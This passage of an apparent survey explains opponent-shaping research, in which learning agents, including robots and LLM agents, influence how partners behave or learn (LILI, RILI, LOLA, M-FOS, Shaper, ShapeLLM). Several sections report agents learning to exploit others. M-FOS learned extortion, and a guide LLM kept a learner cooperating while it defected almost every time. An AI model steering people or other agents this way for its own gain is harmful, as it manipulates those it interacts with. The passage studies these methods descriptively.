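In a simple pursuit task, the guide influences its target through where it finishes each encounter. The target sits somewhere on a circle, and the guide has 50 steps to approach it. The guide can't see the target, but it loses more points when it is further from it. Before the next encounter, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) clockwise if the guide finished inside the circle, or anticlockwise if it finished outside.

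The guide always starts from the same off-centre point, so some targets are closer than others. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the guide starts halfway between the centre and the top, a target at the top is 0.5 away and one at the bottom is 1.5 away. The guide can choose which way the target moves next by stopping just short of it or just beyond it, although this makes the guide do slightly worse in the current encounter. LILI learned to alternate between stopping short and going beyond, so that the target moved back and forth near the guide's starting point.

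Xie and colleagues compared this with a version of LILI that maximised only the reward of the current encounter. That version predicted the target's position and went straight to it each time, but it earned less because it did nothing to keep the target nearby. Another method modelled the target as moving independently of the guide's behaviour. It failed to predict the target's position and went to the centre of the circle, which is never very far from any target. The guide therefore needed both a model in which its own behaviour affects the partner and an objective that includes reward from later encounters. In the other simulations, which involved landing a spacecraft and driving, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the guide, and the two versions of LILI performed the same.

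In the pursuit task, LILI's final average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that could see the target and −5.05 for SAC, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm LILI is built on. LILI also performed well despite considerable randomness in the target's movements. It did worse when the target reacted to a longer history of the guide's behaviour. When that history covered the last 11 encounters, LILI scored −4.49, not much better than SAC's −5.16, even though its encoder received the records of all 11. Xie and colleagues expect people to react mainly to recent encounters, which would make them easier to model than this target.

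### Air hockey against a robot and a person

In a physical test, one robot arm hit a puck and another, controlled by LILI, tried to block it. The striker could aim left, middle or right, and always changed its aim to avoid where the blocker had last ended up. The blocker earned one point for each block and an extra point if the shot was on the left.

A blocker that moved at random stopped 18 percent of the shots. SAC learned to cover one half of the table and stopped 44 percent of the last 100 shots, while LILI stopped 91 percent. LILI also got the striker to aim left in 41 percent of the last 200 shots. The maximum possible was 50 percent, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. Against the version of LILI that ignored later encounters, the striker aimed in all three directions equally often. Influencing the striker raised the average reward per shot from 1.0 to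 1.15.

Xie and colleagues then tested the blocker against one expert human player, who also aimed away from the last block. SAC stopped 18 of 40 shots, and a version of LILI without influence stopped 29. The full version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against the robot's precise shots but often failed against a person's less exact ones. The experiment therefore showed that LILI could anticipate a person who followed a familiar rule, but not that it could influence one.

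### Keeping the partner's strategy stable

LILI has to learn how its partner changes and also how to respond to every strategy the partner might adopt. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, reduced this work by rewarding the guide when its partner's strategy stayed the same. Their method, SILI, uses the reward

R = (1 − β) R_task + β R_stable, where R_stable = −d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁)

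The distance d measures how much the predicted strategy has changed since the last encounter, and β sets how much stability matters. SILI usually worked better when it sorted strategies into clusters and subtracted 1 for any move between clusters, because small errors in the predicted strategy then didn't count as changes.

In a driving task, the guide had to overtake a slower car before a hazard in the centre lane. If the guide moved to the left lane early enough, the other driver would move right in the next encounter. Otherwise, the other driver would cut into whichever lane the guide had last used. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions, by establishing the convention that faster cars pass on the left.

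The extra reward can also keep the guide influencing its partner before doing so raises its task reward. In a communication task, a speaker used a code to tell the guide where to go, and changed the code at random unless the guide came close, which required a detour. SILI learned to make the detour early and then found the right destinations. LILI discovered the detour much later, after about 1,250 encounters, but its task reward fell and it stopped making it.

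A guide loses nothing in the long term by stabilising its partner if it can induce the partner to keep a strategy that is at least as good for the guide as any other. Some partners can't be induced to keep a strategy. The air hockey striker, for example, changed its aim after every shot whatever the blocker did. Wang and colleagues tested SILI on seven simulated tasks, all with partners whose rules allowed the guide to stabilise them.

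### Partners that change in different ways

LILI and SILI both learn a single rule for how partners react. If one person avoids the block a robot last picked and another copies it, no single rule predicts both. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, therefore added a second hidden quantity, p, which describes the latent dynamics of the current partner. Their method, RILI, makes its prediction in three steps:

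zᵢ = Encoder₁(τᵢ)

p = Encoder₂(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ₋₂, zᵢ₋₃)

zᵢ₊₁ = F̂(p, zᵢ, τᵢ)

The agent infers the partner's strategy in each encounter and uses the last four strategies to infer how the partner changes. It predicts the partner's next strategy from both inferences. The policy also receives a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, so it can choose a safe action when the partner's behavior is hard to predict.

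In simulations where the partner switched to a different rule about once every 100 encounters, RILI did about as well as an agent that could see the partner's strategy. LILI and SILI did little better than SAC. After about 300 different rules in a version of the pursuit task, RILI could still handle the first five. Parekh and Losey also asked people online how they would avoid the pursuer, and turned the answers into four new rules. RILI's performance dropped at first with these rules, then recovered over the course of 1,000 encounters, which would be a long time for a person to wait.

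Parekh and Losey tested RILI with people in two experiments. One was a game of tag in which 22 participants took turns hiding on a circle from a virtual pursuer that started with no experience. Over 15,000 rounds, RILI caught them 37 percent more often than LILI did. The pursuer started in the upper half of the circle, so it benefited when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often against RILI than against LILI, so RILI seems to have influenced them as well as predicted them. However, Parekh and Losey had limited each move to a quarter of the circle to get more varied behaviour, because everyone in early trials fled to the opposite side.

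The second experiment allowed much less time for learning. A robot arm had to pick the same block as a person, out of five coloured blocks, without seeing the person's choice. Its reward depended on how close it came. Parekh and Losey first trained the robot in 10,000 encounters with simulated people who copied it, avoided it or ignored it. Then each of 11 participants played 30 rounds with each method.

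LILI picked the middle block 87 percent of the time, but the people playing with it picked that block only 34 percent of the time. Like the centre of the circle, the middle block is a reasonable choice for a robot that can't predict its partner. RILI used all five blocks and matched 10 of the 11 participants more often than LILI did. Participants were told to choose a pattern and stick to it, which suits a method that infers the partner's rule from four consecutive encounters.

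Parekh and Losey also derived a limit on how much worse RILI might do with new partners. If costs run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with N known partners + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ]

KL measures how far the learned estimates of z and p have moved from the standard distribution that training started from. Even if KL were zero, a result that holds with 95 percent probability would have a margin of 0.26 with 40 known partners, about a quarter of the scale. The result also assumes that new partners come from the same population as the known ones.

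An encoder trained on simulated partners can be wrong about real people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) therefore replaces the encoder with a method that continually compares the partner's behaviour with known types of strategy. The method gives more weight to types that fit better, but keeps some weight on the others so that it can react if the partner switches during an episode. With a new partner, it should do at least as well as an agent that gives the best response to the most similar strategy from its training.

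*Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns types of behaviour during play and separately infers how each opponent is behaving. Across twelve games, the method had the lowest total regret, a measure of lost reward, after opponents switched strategies. The paper treats regret separately from the model's fit to observed behaviour, because a close fit does not guarantee a useful response.

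### When influence wears off

People may also learn to resist a guide's influence. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 people in a driving simulator each meet a self-driving car 36 times. The car tried to slow them down, for example by moving into their lane. At first they often gave way, but by the last encounters the online participants passed the car more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skill alone is unlikely to explain their improvement.

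The car in this experiment didn't use LILI. It assumed that a person always responds to the car's plan in the way that earns the person the most points. But Sagheb and colleagues argue that LILI and RILI have a related weakness. LILI assumes that the partner's way of changing stays the same, and RILI allows it to vary but doesn't consider that the guide's own behaviour may be the cause. Their model therefore has two levels:

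zₜ₊₁ = g_short(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ, φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = g_long(sₜ, aₜ, φₜ)

Here, a includes both agents' actions. The strategy z can change quickly, such as when a driver decides to brake. φ changes slowly and affects how z changes. For example, it might reflect that a driver has become more aggressive after the car cut in several times. A guide with this model can estimate whether cutting in now will make the driver harder to deal with later. In studies with 11 people near a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, each with more than 25 encounters, guides based on this framework kept their influence better than existing methods did.

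One way to keep influence is to be unpredictable, so that people can't learn to take advantage of the robot, but this also makes the robot harder to trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, made the trade-off explicit. Their controller estimates where a driver would place the car on a scale from assertive to defensive. A driver who thinks the car is defensive is more likely to push ahead. The controller then minimises

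β C_influence + (1 − β) C_trust

C_influence is high when the driver expects the car to give way, and C_trust is high when the car behaves erratically. The car must also keep the cost of the immediate driving task within a fixed limit. Mun and colleagues tested the controller in simulations, in a user study and on real vehicles that had to merge repeatedly. The controller did its task about as well as methods that relied on unpredictability, and users trusted it significantly more.

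### Acting in order to learn about the partner

The guides in these experiments mostly learned about their partners as a by-product of doing the task. A guide can also choose an action in order to learn from the partner's response, as Student-Aware Teaching did with its probes. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to a self-driving car that must determine whether another driver is paying attention.

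The car keeps a probability b(k) for each kind of driver k, and uses Bayes' rule to turn this belief into a new one, b′, after each response from the driver. It chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

H(b) − H(b′) + λ r_goal, where H(b) = −Σ b(k) log b(k)

H is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty, so the difference between the two entropies is the information the car gains. The last term covers ordinary driving goals, including safety, and λ sets their weight.

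Suppose the car thinks the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before and the car learns nothing. Suppose that if it edges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes 90 percent of the time and a distracted one 20 percent. Braking would raise the probability that the driver is attentive to 82 percent, and failing to brake would lower it to 11 percent. On average, about 0.6 bits of uncertainty would remain, so edging over would give the car about 0.4 bits of information.

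The program found several such tests on its own. It edged into the next lane, braked slightly in front of another car and crept forward at an intersection. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The program identified whether they were paying attention more accurately with these tests than by passive observation. It also backed off when the driver seemed distracted.

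Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, but they point out that a test might change it, for example by making a defensive driver aggressive. They also didn't find out whether people mind being tested. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) likewise got better results from active tests than from passive learning in driving simulations, but it still used a fixed model of the person. The problem becomes harder when a car can also talk to the person inside it. Feng points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) that such a car helps shape the behaviour it must use to infer the driver's state.

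### Steering learners with extra rewards

A guide can also use tests to find out how its partners learn. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, studied a guide that stays outside the game and pays the players extra rewards. For example, a government might subsidise a new technology until enough people use it. One of their test games is the stag hunt:

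| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 gathers** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players do best if they hunt together, but a player who hunts alone gets nothing. If the other player hunts with probability q, hunting earns 5q on average and gathering earns 2 + 2q. Hunting is therefore better only if q is above 2/3. Two naive learners that both start below this level will drift towards gathering. If each hunts half the time, a guide can reverse the drift by paying slightly more than 0.5 for hunting. Once both players hunt more than two thirds of the time, they will keep moving towards hunting without payment.

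How much to pay, and for how long, depends on how the players learn. Huang and colleagues assume that the players are "Markovian", meaning that their next policies depend only on their current policies and the rewards:

πₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | πₜ, r + uₜ)

Here π stands for the policies of all the players, r for the game's own rewards and uₜ for the guide's payments, which can't be negative. The guide doesn't know the learning rule f, but it has a list F of possible rules and can simulate each one. It looks for the steering strategy ψ that maximises

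(1/|F|) Σ_f E[ β η_goal(π_T₊₁) − Σₜ η_cost(πₜ, uₜ) ]

The sum covers every rule on the list. For each rule, η_goal measures how good the players' policies are after T steps, η_cost is the amount the guide pays at each step, and β sets the weight of the result relative to the cost.

If the guide knew the players' learning rule, it could decide what to pay by looking only at their current policies. When it doesn't, the same policies could belong to fast learners who have received small payments or slow learners who have received large ones, and the two groups need different payments from then on. The guide can tell them apart only by remembering what it paid and how they responded, so its strategy has to depend on that history. It gets only one run with the real players, so all its training takes place beforehand in simulation. During the real run its strategy stays fixed, but the payments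 depend on what has happened so far.

When there are only a few candidate rules, the guide can summarise the history as a belief about which rule is correct and update that belief after each step, as in the two-doors example.

Huang and colleagues prove that a successful steering strategy exists if the true learning rule is on the list and the guide can identify it with high probability through some sequence of payments. The guide must then have enough time left to steer the players from wherever they have ended up. For a common family of learning rules, it can steer them successfully if it has enough steps and can make large enough payments, and if the players' updates tend to follow their incentives. The players must also start with some chance of taking every action, because these rules never raise an action's probability from zero. If a suitable strategy exists and β is large enough,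 maximising the objective brings the players close to the goal under every rule on the list.

Huang and colleagues tested the belief-based method in the stag hunt with two possible average learning rates, 0.7 and 1.0. They compared it with strategies trained for only one of these rates. Success meant ending within 0.01 of the best possible result after 500 steps.

| Steering strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost with slow learners | Success with fast learners | Cost with fast learners |
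|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Uses a belief about the learning rate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The belief-based strategy avoided most unnecessary payments to fast learners, but it failed with slow learners more often than the strategy trained for them. If success matters most, a guide would do better to assume that the learners are slow and accept the higher cost.

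When there are many possible learning rules, keeping a belief about all of them takes too much computation, so Huang and colleagues divide the run into two phases. The guide first chooses payments that help it identify the partner's learning rule, then steers as if the most likely rule were correct.

They tested this method with ten players who all had to choose the same action for the guide to benefit. Some players slowed their learning when payments went above a certain level, which could earn them more in total. Each player could be one of three types, so there were 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. The guide learned nothing from payments below that level, because the players who would slow down above it behaved just like the others. A guide that chose its test payments deliberately identified the players' types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while one that chose them at random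 needed more than 300. After 30 steps of deliberate testing, the guide steered the players nearly as well as one that knew their types from the start.

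## How can an agent influence the way another agent learns?

LILI and its successors had to learn from experience how their partners change. But many artificial learners follow a similar rule, adjusting their policy slightly in whichever direction raises their own reward. A guide that knows this rule can calculate the learner's next step and how its own behaviour would alter that step. Foerster and colleagues based their method, LOLA, on this idea.

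### Deriving LOLA

As before, θ¹ and θ² fix the policies of the guide and the learner, and V¹ and V² are their expected returns. Write ∇₁ for the slopes of a return with respect to θ¹, meaning how fast it rises as each number in θ¹ grows, and ∇₂ for the slopes with respect to θ². A naive learner then makes the update

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

where η is its step size. LOLA maximises the guide's return after this update, which for small steps is roughly

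V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² · ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The last term multiplies the learner's move by what the guide gains from it. Since Δθ² depends on θ¹, the guide can improve the result by changing its own policy, and it does so in the direction

∇₁V¹ + η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

A naive learner would follow only ∇₁V¹. The extra term combines ∇₂V¹, which measures how much the guide would gain if the learner behaved differently, with ∇₁∇₂V², which measures how a change in the guide's policy would alter the direction of the learner's update. If either is zero, the guide has no reason to shape the learner. Foerster and colleagues simplify the formula by ignoring that ∇₂V¹ also depends on θ¹.

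### A worked example

Suppose two firms share a project. The guide puts in effort x and the learner puts in effort y, with the returns

V¹ = y − x²/2 and V² = xy − y²/2

The raised numbers on V label the players, while x² and y² are squares. The guide's return rises with the learner's effort, y, and falls with its own effort, x. The learner gains more from its effort when the guide works harder, and its best choice is y = x. The learner starts at y = 0 without this information, but it follows the slope of its return, x − y. With η = 0.5, its first step takes it to y = 0.5x.

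A guide that ignores learning treats y as fixed. Its own effort then only lowers its profit, so it sets x = 0 and both firms earn nothing. A guide that predicts the learner's step but treats it as a constant, like Zhang and Lesser's, also sets x = 0. A guide that looks one step ahead, as LOLA does, maximises 0.5x − x²/2 and sets x = 0.5. The learner keeps adjusting until y = 0.5 too. A guide that plans for the final outcome predicts that y will end up equal to x, so it maximises x − x²/2 and sets x = 1.

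| Guide | Effort x | Return once y has followed | Return if y stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks one step ahead | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Plans for the final outcome | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A guide that plans further ahead gains more if the learner follows and loses more if it doesn't. If x is how far ahead the guide plans and p is the probability it assigns to the learner following, its expected gain is px − x²/2, which is highest at x = p. The guide should therefore plan as far ahead as it can (x = 1) only if its model makes it certain that the learner will follow.

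### LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues described each policy with five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. If the guide becomes more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates, cooperation brings the learner a higher reward, and the learner's next update makes the learner more likely to cooperate. The extra term in LOLA accounts for this effect.

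Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents received an average reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents' policies were consistent with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, that figure fell to 66 percent and their average reward fell to −1.17.

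Pairing one LOLA agent with one naive learner is a cleaner test of guidance. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners, though the guide gained more. (Two LOLA agents do better still, even though each wrongly takes the other for a naive learner, an inconsistency that a later method, COLA, tries to remove.)

So far the guide could read θ² directly. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates it from the learner's behaviour:

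θ̂² = the θ² that maximises Σₜ log π(bₜ | sₜ; θ²)

Here bₜ is what the learner did in state sₜ. The guide picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable and keeps refitting them to recent data, because the learner keeps changing. This agent model replaces only the learner's parameters, so the guide still has to know what the learner is rewarded for and how it updates its parameters.

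They tested this version in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but when an agent takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners grabbed every coin, which earns 0 on average. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had to estimate them.

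### Why the choice of parameters matters

Part of that drop comes from noise in the estimates, but Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a deeper problem, which is that LOLA's update depends on how a policy is parameterized, even when the policy itself is the same.

In the example of the two firms, suppose the guide's model records the learner's effort in half-units, as w = 2y. A learner that adjusts w with a step size of 0.5 moves y by only 0.125(x − y), so a guide that looks one step ahead now sets x = 0.125 instead of 0.5. Both versions of the model describe the same current behaviour, and a guide that has seen only that behaviour can't tell which is right. This ambiguity is worse with neural networks because countless sets of weights produce the same policy.

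Zhao and colleagues' method, POLA, measures the size of an update by how much behaviour changes. The guide looks for the new parameters θ that maximise

V¹(θ, θ²′) − β D(π_old, π_θ)

where D measures how differently the guide's old and new policies act, and β sets how strongly to penalise a change. θ²′ is the learner's updated policy, which the guide predicts by solving the same kind of problem from the learner's side. Every part of the calculation depends only on behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues could prove that equivalent policies lead to equivalent updates, as long as each problem has a single best solution.

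In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, a policy consists of five probabilities. LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat in the original coordinates, but never found it when the probabilities were rewritten in different coordinates that could still express every policy. A practical approximation of POLA still found it in most cases. When the agents used recurrent neural networks, which can remember the whole game, LOLA agents often ended up always defecting, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent that always defected. When POLA agents had to model the opponent from its actions, they did about as well in the prisoner's dilemma and only slightly worse in the Coin Game.

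However, POLA takes a lot of computation because each update requires simulating many games, including the learner's imagined updates. The agents in these experiments also had access to the exact rules of the simulation.

### Shaping without simulating the learner's updates

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoided simulating updates altogether. They assume that the learner chooses its actions by a version of the Boltzmann formula:

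π̂²(b | s) = exp(Q²(s, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(Q²(s, b′))

Q²(s, b) is the learner's expected return after action b. This return depends on how the guide reacts, so the guide can change the learner's behaviour by changing the return from each action. If the guide defects more often after the learner defects, Q² for defecting falls and the formula predicts less defection. The guide can estimate this effect from past games.

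In the Coin Game on a 3-by-3 grid, LOQA trained in 2 hours and POLA in 8 on the same type of processor. LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators, and lost only 0.05 per step against an agent that took every coin. On larger grids, retaliating takes several steps, so an agent is less likely to discover it by chance. All LOQA runs still met a strict standard for reciprocal cooperation on grids up to 6 by 6, while no POLA run met it on any grid larger than 3 by 3. However, LOQA makes a stronger assumption about the learner, and it can't shape an agent whose actions don't follow that agent's own expected returns.

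Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduces the calculation further. An agent's advantage at step t, Aₜ, is how much better things turn out for it after the actions just taken than it could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the guide's own advantage with

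A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

The sum covers the guide's past advantages, with recent ones counting for more, and A²ₜ is the learner's current advantage. The guide favours actions that help the learner if things have gone well for the guide, and actions that hurt the learner if they have gone badly.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the guide and +1 for the learner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the learner cooperated in the last round and this gave the guide an advantage of +1, then A* = −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.31, so the guide becomes more likely to cooperate in this situation. If the learner defected and the guide's last advantage was −1, then A* = −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, so the guide becomes less likely to cooperate. Over many games, this produces something close to tit-for-tat, as Duque and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma.

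Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the extra terms in LOLA and LOQA are also products of the two agents' advantages. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain these products. Advantage Alignment needs only one change to a standard training algorithm, but during training it needs the learner's advantages, and therefore the learner's rewards. In a negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both sides' valuations public because the comparison with ordinary learners would otherwise have unfairly favored their method.

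### Treating a whole learning run as one game

LOLA still looks only one step ahead, so in the two-firm example it earned only three quarters of the possible return. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed this limit with a method called M-FOS, which treats the learner's entire training as one long game, or meta-game. Each move in the meta-game lasts for a whole episode of the original game.

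- The meta-state consists of the policies both agents used in the last episode.
- The meta-action is the guide's choice of policy for the next episode.
- The reward is the guide's return in that episode.

Between episodes, the learner updates itself by its own rule f. The guide looks for a meta-policy M that maximises

E[ Σₜ R¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ) ], where θ¹ₜ₊₁ ~ M(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ) and θ²ₜ₊₁ = f(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

The guide doesn't need to know f. It improves M by ordinary trial and error over successive learning runs, each with a new learner and 100 updates.

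In the two-firm example, a guide trained on whole learning runs would learn to put in an effort close to 1. It could also learn to stop working in the last episode, when the learner still sets y near 1 because it hasn't yet adjusted to the change. The guide would then get a return of about 1 instead of 0.5.

M-FOS did something similar in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average rewards per round.

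| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative. It then alternated between defecting and a milder policy that drew the learner back towards cooperation. The learner scored less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, because its updates were too small to reach the best response before M-FOS changed policy again.

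Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees the guide's next policy and plays a best response to it, so there was no delay to exploit. M-FOS then learned extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. An extortioner ties the two players' rewards together so that the opponent gains by cooperating, but the extortioner gains more. For example, it might ensure that its average reward exceeds the −2 of mutual defection by three times as much as the opponent's does. An opponent that always cooperates would then average −1.57 and the extortioner −0.71. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against the best-responding opponent.

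The result against LOLA is less solid than it appears in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better result for each opponent. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with one algorithm, but with the other, M-FOS and LOLA both averaged about −1.

### Where the agent model went

LOLA explicitly predicts the learner's next update, and LILI's encoder predicts the partner's next strategy. M-FOS makes neither prediction explicitly. Its meta-policy maps the current situation directly to the guide's next policy, and whatever it has learned about how learners change is spread through its weights. Designers no longer have to write down a learning rule that may be wrong, but they also have no prediction to compare with what the learner does and no single assumption to correct. If the learners change, the guide may need more training.

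Learning without a model of the learner also takes a lot of experience. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal result for a simplified version of M-FOS. This amount grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the original game and with the number of agents. The experience the method used also grew exponentially in experiments with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

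M-FOS can take whole policies as input only when they consist of a few numbers. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues instead gave it recordings of the last episode, and used one network to choose a strategy and another to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) merged the two networks into one recurrent network called Shaper. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new learner arrives, so it holds both what has happened in the current episode, which tit-for-tat needs, and how the learner has changed over earlier ones.

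Researchers tested Shaper in a longer prisoner's dilemma and in a gridworld version, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then meet to play a round. An agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins, for example, has a 25 percent chance of cooperating. Each table cell gives the guide's reward, then the learner's. The Good Shepherd is an earlier shaping method with no memory of its own.

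| Guide | Prisoner's dilemma, per round | Gridworld version, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |

In the gridworld, Shaper influenced the learner through the coins it left behind. Early in the learner's training, Shaper picked up most of the coins, especially the defect coins. The learner therefore collected mostly cooperate coins, earned some reward from them and came to prefer them. Both agents then earned far more than two naive learners did, and their combined reward was the highest of any pair, although learners earned slightly more when paired with the other two guides. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the same method left the learner much worse off than mutual defection would have. Shaper's training rewarded only its own return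 in both games, so whether the learner benefited depended on the game.

Khan and colleagues also had the learner stop learning after two episodes. In response, Shaper switched to exploiting the learner's final policy and averaged −0.8 per round. Without its memory of earlier episodes, it averaged −1.25.

Their experiments cast doubt on the Coin Game as a test of shaping. A trained guide can take all the coins before a beginner reaches any, which stops the beginner from learning. The positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just defected, so a guide can retaliate without remembering anything. The memoryless Good Shepherd scored about as well as Shaper in this game.

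### Shaping between language models

None of these methods transfers directly to language models. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, and language models have billions. Shaper relies on a recurrent network's memory, which transformers don't have. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, therefore put the memory into the prompt. In their method, ShapeLLM, the guide's prompt includes both players' moves from the last round and how often each combination of moves has occurred since the start of the trial.

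Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updated its weights after every episode, and the guide updated its own only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024, and each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D".

The games were matching pennies, a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and chicken, in which each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but both lose 5 points if they crash. In the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A "cooperative" version raised the guide's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6.

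| Game | Two naive learners, average each | Guide | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the guide eventually defected almost every time while the learner kept cooperating. The guide first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while so that the learner would go on cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. The learner could have earned ten times as much by defecting. One likely reason it didn't is that a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting would earn more.

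In the stag hunt, the guide's best outcome was also the learner's. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled for the safe option, hunting hare, but every pair with a guide learned to hunt stag.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the guide's extra information could explain its success by giving one of two naive learners a count of the moves made so far in the episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player won most of the time with the original move labels. Changing the labels changed how its opponent tended to start, and the better-informed player then always lost. ShapeLLM won against both kinds of opponent.

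The method also worked against learners that started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time, but each of these learners had its own guide, trained alongside it. The final tests paired each guide with the learner it had trained with, so they don't show that a trained guide could influence a new learner, as M-FOS and Shaper did. The agents also couldn't talk to each other, although talking is the most obvious way for one language model to influence another.

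### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment to train language models that cooperate without letting others exploit them. They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in all three of their games, although they had started out fairly cooperative. These greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which was too cooperative when set to reason only briefly.

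In one of the games, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each player states how many of each item it wants, and if the two ask for more of an item than there is, it is divided in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats, ten books and no balls. One player values each hat at 10 and each book at 1, and the other the reverse. If each asks only for its favourite items, both get 100. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything, worth 55. But if only one asks for everything, it gets 105 and leaves the other with 50, so the game has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

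A second game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much coins are worth to it in that round. Each player sends one message before asking for coins, and they can divide the coins well only if they tell each other about their hands. Both hands become public after the round, so a player that lied may face retaliation in the next one. The third game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it.

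To calculate advantages for language models, Piche and colleagues ran games in groups that each shared a random seed. The seed fixed the item values and other chance events, so differences in return came from what the agents did. An action's advantage was the return that followed it, minus the average return at the same point in the other games of the group. The models trained against both current and older versions of themselves.

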